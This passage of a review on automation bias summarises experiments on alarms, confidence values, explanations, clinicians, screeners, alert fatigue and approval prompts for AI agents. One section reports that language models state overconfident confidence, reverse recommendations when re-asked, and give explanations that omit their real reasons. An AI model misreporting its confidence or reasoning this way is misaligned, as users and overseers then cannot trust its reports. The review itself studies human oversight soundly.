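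| What students knew | Relied on silence without checking | Complied with alerts without checking | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy: 74% | 49% | 30% | 265 |
| Hit rate: 87%; correct rejection rate: 69% | 36% | 31% | 256 |
| PPV: 54%; NPV: 92% | 85% | 17% | 278 |

Students who knew the predictive values mostly trusted the aid's silences and checked its alerts. This made sense because the aid was right far more often when it stayed silent than when it gave an alert. Someone who mistakes the hit rate and correct rejection rate for the chances that an alert and a silence are right will conclude that alerts are more reliable. Students given those rates checked silences the most.

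Most of the gain in score came from the joystick task. Students who knew they could rely on the aid's silence spent less time looking at photos, so the information helped them more in deciding where to look than in spotting the aid's errors.

In a second experiment, Schuler gave 26 students the predictive values as percentages, 26 the same values as frequencies (counts of cases), and 26 no information. Other research suggests that people reason better with frequencies than with percentages. This time the aid was right 67% of the time when it gave an alert and 75% of the time when it did not.

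In the first quarter of the session, students given frequencies relied on 48% of silences without checking, compared with 28% and 29% in the other two groups. More of them also came to follow almost every silence. But the groups did not differ reliably in average reliance over the session or in total score. By the last quarter, all three groups complied with 55% to 57% of alerts without checking.

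The uninformed students probably caught up because they received feedback after every trial. Predictive values of 67% and 75% also give less reason to treat alerts and silences differently than values of 54% and 92% do. Disclosure should therefore help most when the two values are far apart and users seldom learn whether the aid was right, as with most detectors of rare dangers.

### Alerts with several levels

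A likelihood alarm divides alerts into levels by the strength of the evidence. For example, a yellow light for "potentially too high" and a red light for "too high" might replace a single red light. Users then know how strong the evidence is for each alert, not only how reliable alerts are on average.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm designs in the simulated chemical plant. The 44 student participants couldn't check the containers. All three designs had the same sensitivity and produced 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which about 29 were true. The first had only red alerts (PPV 0.43), the second had red (0.88) and yellow (0.29), and the third had red (0.88), amber (0.50) and yellow (0.18).

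The last two columns of the table show estimates of how well students separated true alerts from false ones. Students had no evidence other than an alert's colour, so the estimates assume that they responded equally often to true and false alerts of the same colour.

| Design | Alerts that students acted on | True alerts followed | False alerts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 56% | 56% |
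| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 60% | 27% |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 69% | 23% |

Likelihood alarms clearly helped users reject wrong advice here, and most of the benefit came from fewer needless actions. Wiczorek and colleagues found no reliable difference in the number of faulty containers that students missed, but with about 15 students per design, they could have overlooked a moderate difference.

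Students who saw three colours of alert ignored nearly all the yellow ones. This was sensible because only about 6 of the 34 yellow alerts (18%) were true, and the scoring penalised misses and needless actions equally. In a riskier system, where a miss was 20 times as harmful as a needless action, the cut-off for acting would be 4.8%, and ignoring yellow alerts would be a serious mistake. Designers should therefore compare the share of lowest-level alerts that are true with the cut-off for acting, and explicitly tell users to respond if that share is higher.

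The third colour may also have added less than the table suggests. Students acted on most red and amber alerts and treated yellow much like green, so a single alert with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. That alert would have sounded 34 times with a PPV of about 0.68. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) raise the same concern, that users given more levels could simplify by treating some of them alike.

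The colours of a likelihood alarm can also help people decide what to check. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey let some students look at the underlying data. These students made better decisions about alerts than students who could not check, both with a single alert and with a likelihood alarm. Checking harmed performance on their other task with the single alert but not with the likelihood alarm, and the likelihood alarm with checking gave the best results overall. However, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checks more costly and found that the likelihood alarm had no advantage over a single alert.

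### Confidence values

A confidence value is similar to a likelihood alarm but applies to any advice. It can be a percentage or a phrase such as "highly confident".

For a user with no other evidence, confidence values change the best decision only if they identify cases in which the advice is more likely wrong than right. For example, an aid might be right in 80 of 100 choices. If it is right in 47 of the 50 cases marked "high confidence" and 33 of the 50 marked "low confidence", following all its advice is still best. If it instead marks only 10 cases as doubtful and is right in 3 of them, the user can reverse its advice in those 10 and be right 84 times. Users with their own evidence can gain from less extreme values, because they know when to give that evidence more weight.

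In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested confidence values with 131 students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended the better vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these phrases meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and both figures were accurate.

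Students took account of the phrases. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted slightly less of the right advice when confidence was lower (87%, compared with 91%). These effects roughly cancelled out, and students who saw the phrases did no better overall than those who saw no confidence values.

The confidence values could have helped students only a little. When students practiced without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time. If their errors were independent of the aid's and they weighed all the evidence perfectly, the confidence values would have raised their accuracy only from about 86% to 88%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the usefulness of confidence values that separate good advice from bad more sharply.

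The second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* gave users even less information. Fifty-six students steered a ship to avoid collisions while an aid advised them which way to turn. Half of them also saw the aid's confidence in its advice.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

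Users could hardly guess from values of 78% and 67% that the first kind of advice was always right and the second kind was wrong two times in five. Students who saw these values followed 76% of correct turn advice and 61% of incorrect turn advice, while students who did not see them followed 75% and 51%. Neither difference between the groups was statistically reliable. The gap between how often students followed correct and incorrect advice was, if anything, narrower with the values (15 percentage points) than without them (24 points).

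Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence accepted wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judging whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots gained nothing from seeing an aid's certainty, in any format the researchers used.

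*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) gives a more encouraging result. People could control a robot themselves or let it navigate automatically. The robot gave informed assessments of its own ability, random ones or none. People adjusted how much they controlled the robot based on its assessments, and tasks failed less often with informed assessments than with none. These users had a good alternative to relying on the robot when its ability was in doubt, because they could take over.

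### Explanations and transparency

Transparency means showing users what an aid is doing or why. Tatasciore and colleagues tested transparency in the same experiment as the confidence values. In one block of missions, students saw mainly how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other, they also saw graphs showing how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a student could find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

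Among students without confidence values, this extra detail raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%, while acceptance of wrong advice barely changed, from 28% to 27%. Overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86%, and correct decisions became about a second faster. Transparency therefore passed the test, but entirely by reducing disuse, and it offers almost nothing to a designer worried mainly about misuse.

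Other studies found no clear improvement. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 126 people online to work out which of six ships was reacting to their own in a hostile way. Participants moved their ship step by step and watched how the others responded. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half the participants also saw a short explanation, for example that a particular ship had shadowed theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves.

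People agreed with the aid 87% of the time overall and 71% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is hard to explain by coincidence, because someone choosing at random among six ships would rarely pick the same wrong one. People identified the ship and its behaviour correctly 75% of the time with the aid, compared with roughly 50% alone and 87% for the aid itself.

The explanation did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong advice (74% with it and 68% without), but it raised their trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The study had few errors to analyse because each person saw only 16 pieces of advice, about two of which were wrong. Even so, there is no sign that the explanation reduced misuse, as the researchers had hoped it would.

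This may be because the explanation described the evidence for the highlighted ship but not for the other five. A wrongly highlighted ship would come with the same kind of explanation, and users would have to know how many matching moves an innocent ship makes by chance to notice the error.

In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers explained to 72 students before the task that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. In an earlier study by the same group, the aid had ignored the rules. The students followed 72% of right turn advice, compared with 66% of turn advice in the earlier study. They accepted 68% of wrong advice, down from 85%.

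Those changes are in the right direction, but they come from comparing separate studies, and the aid's method changed along with the explanation. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations, and a gap of four percentage points between right and wrong advice is tiny. Students who reported more trust tended to follow the aid more (a correlation of 0.45), which helps only if they also knew when not to follow it.

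Explanations can make people follow less advice without improving their choices. Schoeffer and colleagues describe their earlier experiment on explanations that highlight the features behind an AI's recommendation. People rejected more recommendations when the explanations highlighted features linked to gender, and fewer when they highlighted only features relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

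### Why the results differ

Whether more information helps depends partly on whether it distinguishes one case from another. Knowing that an aid has a 24% false alarm rate gives a user no reason to reject one alert and follow the next. Users do get such a reason from a red or yellow light, from a graph with the rain missing, and from the freezing probabilities that improved decisions in the road-salting experiment.

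But the graph revealed many of the aid's errors, and students still accepted as much wrong advice as before. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission and took about 11, so lack of time doesn't explain this. They may not have expected to find an error. In a related experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues review, participants learned the aid's reliability before each block of missions. Detailed displays helped them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. People who believe an aid is nearly always right have less reason to look for its mistakes, so they may scrutinize the explanations of the most reliable aids least.

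This suggests putting the signs of a possible error where users will see them without searching. For example, the vehicle display could have marked the rain on the map as "not included in this recommendation". That would work only for errors the software can detect, and the designer should first ask why the software doesn't correct those errors.

Time matters more when the task is demanding. The hostile ship task required people to remember how six ships had moved over many steps. They paused for 2.3 seconds when the explanation first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the previous move, which suggests that they read it. Patton and colleagues think that remembering the movements may have left people too little attention to use the explanation. By contrast, the graphs in the uncrewed vehicle missions saved the students work by doing part of the calculation for them. A good explanation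 for a busy user probably replaces a step the user would otherwise have to do, instead of adding something to read.

### Hedges, percentages and citations from language models

A language model can add any of this information to an answer by writing "this is probably correct", giving a percentage, explaining its reasoning or citing sources. Whether users then reject more wrong answers depends first on whether the added text is related to the model's errors.

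*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) reviews research on models' stated confidence and explanations. On questions with checkable answers, a model's stated confidence can predict whether it is right. But models are often overconfident, and the quality of their estimates varies with the model, the task and how the user asks. A model may also state high confidence and then reverse its recommendation when asked again. Its explanations may leave out what led to the answer.

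Users also don't know what hedged wording means. Students in the vehicle experiment knew that "somewhat confident" meant 60%, but a person reading "probably" in a chatbot's answer doesn't know what percentage it stands for. Hedging every answer is even worse, because it doesn't show users which answers to doubt. If such hedges made users follow 70% instead of 90% of the advice from the aid that is right in 80 of 100 choices, correct decisions would fall from 74 to 62.

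Citations give users something to check. Their value depends on whether people open them, how long that takes and whether the source settles the question. In the fact-checking experiment, the participants who trusted the AI most tended to use the evidence least, so citations may help least with the people most likely to accept a wrong answer. Quoting the relevant passage briefly beside the claim would make checking quicker, though users would still have to read it.

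Showing users arguments against the model's own answer has better evidence behind it. This reduced misuse in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, though extra time to think may explain part of the reduction.

Vardi and Sedoc propose a label for each recommendation based on how the model behaves instead of on what it reports about itself. Their method covers choices between two options and applies four tests in order:

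1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Reorder the options or reword the question without changing its meaning.
3. Add details that make the situation more specific.
4. Move to a broader or related situation.

A recommendation that changes in the first or second test gets the lowest label, "no warrant". One that changes only when the situation becomes more specific gets "conditional warrant", one that holds until the fourth test gets "basic warrant", and one that never changes gets "strong warrant". A manager choosing between two suppliers could then see that the model's preference flipped when the suppliers' names were swapped, which is a good reason to ignore that preference.

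Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 questions from 22 topics. For all seven models, independent people tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger labels, and the relationship was statistically reliable for six. The labels also carried information that the models' stated confidence did not.

This is promising for the first condition because the label singles out particular recommendations as doubtful. Vardi and Sedoc studied models, not users, so how people would respond to such labels remains to be tested. A consistent answer can also be wrong. If a model makes the same mistake however the question is worded, that mistake would receive the strongest label, and a user who took the label as proof would be more likely to accept it.

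## Whether the findings hold for trained staff in real work

A designer can reasonably doubt that these results apply to trained staff. Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and many worked for less than an hour. The signals they looked for were common, they often learned immediately whether they had been right, and a mistake lost them a few points or pennies. A baggage screener, by contrast, may go a whole career without seeing a bomb, and a doctor who dismisses a drug warning may never hear what happened to the patient. Both also have training, colleagues and a job they could lose.

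Training gives staff better evidence of their own, which should help them notice an aid's errors, but rare dangers and missing feedback give them fewer chances to learn what those errors look like. Accountability, like higher stakes, could make staff check the aid more or defer to it more. Training isn't enough by itself, since the army aviators described earlier used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable.

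### Pilots and missile crews

After misused checklists had contributed to several aircraft accidents, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how electronic versions affect pilots' decisions in *Electronic Checklists*. In their simulation, an engine caught fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the other engine. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of pilots followed this advice even though cockpit indicators contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

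The comparison group suggests that a quarter of pilots would have shut down the wrong engine without the automated advice. The advice raised that share by 50 percentage points, to 75%, which is a very large effect on trained people in an emergency. The reliability of this result depends on the number of crews. Simulator studies with professionals are often small, and with four crews per group these percentages would mean three crews against one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

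Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of making such an error. In weak automation bias, people follow the aid without looking at readily available evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the aid anyway. This matters for the third view because making evidence easier to inspect should help with weak bias but may do little about strong bias. For both, Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add friction, such as prompts that make people reflect on the advice before accepting it.

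Organisations also influence which errors their staff make. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, and can identify threats and fire at them without human input. They differ mainly in how the two services use them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system had misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so requiring human approval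 did not prevent misuse by compliance.

The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft might be faulty. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, which gave the crew grounds to hold back, but they rejected this information and reported a descending military aircraft.

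The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Only a year earlier, Iraq had struck the warship off Bahrain on which someone had silenced the alarm. A crew that had just seen the consequences of missing a threat had good reason to fire on less evidence.

These cases show that doctrine and training can lead people to follow an aid or overrule it. They can't show which policy is safer, because Kahn and colleagues chose them for their disastrous outcomes and give no figures for how often each crew decided correctly. The two systems also faced different threats, and a policy suited to responding to a ballistic missile may not suit responding to an unidentified aircraft.

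People can also misuse automation when they aren't rushed. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system that wrongly showed money missing from local branches. This led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran those branches, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong. The people who accepted the system's output had plenty of time to check it, but they were not the ones who went to court. High stakes give an operator a reason to check only if the operator, or somebody the operator answers to, would suffer the consequences of an error.

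### Airport screeners

The X-ray experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues compared students on the same task with certified screeners who had up to three years' experience. Participants who had the aid could choose whether it gave no cue, flagged the whole bag or framed the suspected item.

Screeners followed the aid more often than students did, both when it indicated a weapon and when it didn't. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged its reliability more accurately. The screeners' compliance rate (76%) was close to the 75% reliability of the aid's alerts, and their reliance rate (96%) was close to the 100% reliability of its "no target" messages.

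A simpler explanation is that screeners are better at finding weapons, so they agree more often with an aid that is usually right, whether or not they pay attention to it. The last two rows of the table use the published averages of d′ and c to estimate how many weapons each group found with and without the aid.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance | 96% | 88% |
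| Bags with a weapon that people rejected, without the aid | 76% | 48% |
| Bags with a weapon that people rejected, with the aid | 84% | 67% |

The aid flagged every bag that contained a weapon, so the last two rows show how much its alerts changed people's decisions. The increase was about 8 percentage points for screeners and 19 for students. By the same method, screeners without the aid would have cleared about 94% of harmless bags, so their 96% reliance rate is little evidence that the "no target" messages affected them. Students probably depended on the aid more than screeners did, although they agreed with it less often.

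The aid raised students' sensitivity (d′) from 1.15 to 1.49 but left screeners' almost unchanged (2.29 without it and 2.33 with it). An aid tested only on novices may therefore look more useful than it will be to trained staff. Three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid never switched it on.

Trust ratings predicted compliance among students (a correlation of 0.56) but not among screeners (−0.06). There were only 15 students and 12 screeners, so the difference between those correlations could be due to chance.

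The experiment still differed from a checkpoint in important ways. Half the bags contained a gun or a knife, whereas at an airport real weapons are so rare that nearly all alerts would be false. Explosives are harder to recognise, so screeners might depend more on an aid when looking for them. The aid also never missed a weapon, so the study can't show what happens when professionals receive a wrong all-clear.

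### Clinicians and AI diagnoses

Studies in medicine have larger samples. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. In all four, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The studies covered knee MRI scans, heart traces (ECGs), spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so it dominates the pooled results.

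Clinicians' final diagnoses matched the AI's in 71% to 81% of cases, but in many of these cases they had already reached the same diagnosis before seeing the advice. In the endoscopy study, for example, clinicians changed their answer after only about 8% of recommendations. The table shows what they did when the AI contradicted them. These percentages are approximate because they come from published odds ratios.

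| Study | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Accepted wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 13% | 2% |
| Endoscopy | 34% | 17% |
| ECG | 51% | 23% |
| Spinal X-ray | 83% | 16% |

In every study, clinicians accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They weren't consistently better at this than the volunteers in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, who accepted correct advice 59% of the time and wrong advice 16% of the time.

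The main problem in the MRI study was disuse, since clinicians rejected about seven out of eight correct suggestions that contradicted them. Campagner and colleagues recommend telling these clinicians more about what the AI can do. This information should help them tell correct advice from wrong advice as well as encourage them to accept more suggestions. They also rejected nearly all the wrong advice, and simply raising their trust could lead them to accept more of it.

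Clinicians' confidence in their own judgement made a difference in the same study. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, those with low confidence changed their answers only for the better. They seem to have done worse when the AI also highlighted the regions of the scan that had influenced its diagnosis. In the spinal X-ray study, residents gained from the AI but specialists showed no clear gain. That study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its results by rank are only suggestive.

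None of these studies quite tested real work. The clinicians filled in online questionnaires, no patient depended on their answers, and the AI was simulated in at least the ECG and endoscopy studies. Campagner and colleagues' measures combine advice that something is wrong with advice that nothing is wrong, so they can't separate compliance from reliance.

Other research suggests that experience may affect compliance and reliance differently. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, but the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook a problem when the automation gave no warning. Experience may therefore help people question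 an aid's recommendations without helping them notice problems it misses. This is a hypothesis to test, because the two studies come from different fields. A designer who tests senior staff only with wrong alerts could miss the more serious weakness, which is overlooking problems when there is no alert.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Prescribing software used in daily practice warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors can usually override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. The rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies.

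An override rate alone can't show whether hospital staff have alert fatigue, the cry wolf effect in which too many irrelevant alerts lead them to dismiss relevant ones as well. People often blame overrides on alert fatigue, but according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

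Researchers need to know how many overrides were wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. If these are shares of all overrides, then between about 3 and more than 72 of every 80 overrides would be mistakes. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched systematic reviews for a usable measure of alert fatigue. Only one of the 22 reviews they included had such a measure, and it just counted alerts. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but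 it would distinguish staff who have stopped paying attention from staff who never found the alerts useful.

They also suggest comparing different types of alert, because fatigue should make people override all types at similarly high rates. In one study they discuss, override rates varied a lot by type, and drug interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors may have underestimated the risks of interactions. If so, showing more clearly how severe an interaction is would help more than reducing the number of alerts, and making the alerts more selective could cause dangerous misses.

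Several changes look promising:

- **Sending alerts to the right person.** Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, concluded from a review of override rates that giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts was the most successful approach.
- **Grading alerts by severity and asking for reasons.** According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown that hospitals can use tiered alerts and can require a reason for overriding the most serious ones.
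- **Choosing a better moment.** Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

Another proposal is software that learns which alerts each doctor tends to dismiss and stops showing them. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a certain kind of warning would then stop seeing it, and the override rate would fall even as the risk to patients grew. Such software should learn only from overrides that reviewers have judged appropriate.

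Surveys can also be misleading, because a low fatigue score can mean that people have given up on the alerts. One hospital employee reported no fatigue from the alerts in the records system because staff didn't rely on them.

Hospitals seem to know even less about cases where no alert appears than about alerts. Only one of the 22 reviews in Ray and colleagues' study reported negative predictive value, and only one reported the false negative rate. The earlier study of heart disease reminders found no evidence that physicians relied on the absence of a reminder, but a hospital that records only responses to alerts can't tell whether its own doctors do.

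### How people question AI assistants

People who use general AI assistants may have no training in using them, but they ask their own questions without an experimenter watching. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to an assistant's answer. In about three-quarters of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An AI classifier sorted these replies into checking (such as asking for a source), challenging (disputing the answer) and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

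Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The true rate of cross-checking could be higher, because someone who looked up the answer elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it. It could also be lower, because asking the same system "Are you sure?" would count as checking. The data also don't show which answers were wrong, so nobody can say whether 28.7% is too few. That rate would be very good if users questioned exactly the wrong answers, but not if they questioned answers at random.

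About 32% of the answers contained language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The first figure probably includes many false matches, and correcting for them lowers it to about 21%. The second may be too low because the saved records sometimes omit sources that users could see. In records from the search assistant Perplexity, for example, about 40% of answers with citation-like wording had no surviving link or source. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that assistants often mention evidence without making it easy to check.

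Users checked hedged answers only slightly more often. If they checked 100 unhedged answers for every 1,000 they accepted, the estimates imply that they would check about 110 hedged answers for every 1,000 accepted. The association was clearer in technical help, where users checked hedged answers more and challenged them less. These are correlations, and assistants may hedge on questions that users would have doubted anyway.

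Users also checked answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%). This may be because people who run suggested code quickly find out whether it works, while an error in a polished paragraph can go unnoticed. An assistant could therefore help most by showing evidence in tasks where errors are easy to miss.

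### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and many ask for permission before they act. A permission request works much like an alert. It interrupts the user because an action may need attention, and it is useful only if the user sometimes refuses. The equivalent of PPV is the share of requests that the user should refuse, which is very low for a competent agent.

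Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five would do harm. The designer can require approval for every action or only for the 100 riskiest, which include four of the harmful ones. The last row is based on the assumption that users carefully read 20% of requests in the first case and 80% in the second.

| | Ask about every action | Ask about the 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the user should refuse | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
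| Harmful actions with no request | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful actions the user stops | 1 | 3.2 |

Fewer requests prevent more harm here, even though users are never asked about one harmful action. Asking about only the riskiest actions would still be better with a smaller gap in attention, as long as users read those requests at least 1.25 times as carefully as they would read all 1,000.

Users also learn from experience to approve requests. If 0.5% of requests have a problem, someone who reads 100 in a row has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. The agent also usually waits for an answer, so reading each request carefully delays the work. The students in Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment faced similar pressures, and they ignored most alerts when few were true and they had other work to do.

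A doctor who overrides a drug warning knows why they chose the drug, but a user who approves an agent's command may not know what the command is for or what it will change. Requests should therefore describe the consequence ("this permanently deletes 340 files") instead of showing only the command. A user who sees one request at a time could also easily miss that individually harmless actions can be harmful together, such as opening a confidential file and later sending a message to an outside address.

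Designers may add more prompts when people stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla did this with its driver-assistance software, Autopilot. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Within months, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. Unlike another warning light, suspending the feature at least gives drivers a reason to respond.

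### Legal duties

EU law requires some of this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so designers need to confirm which date applies to their product. A warning about automation bias and an override button may not be enough for effective oversight. Patriot's operators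 could decline to confirm an engagement, but that power did little good without the time, training and evidence to use it.
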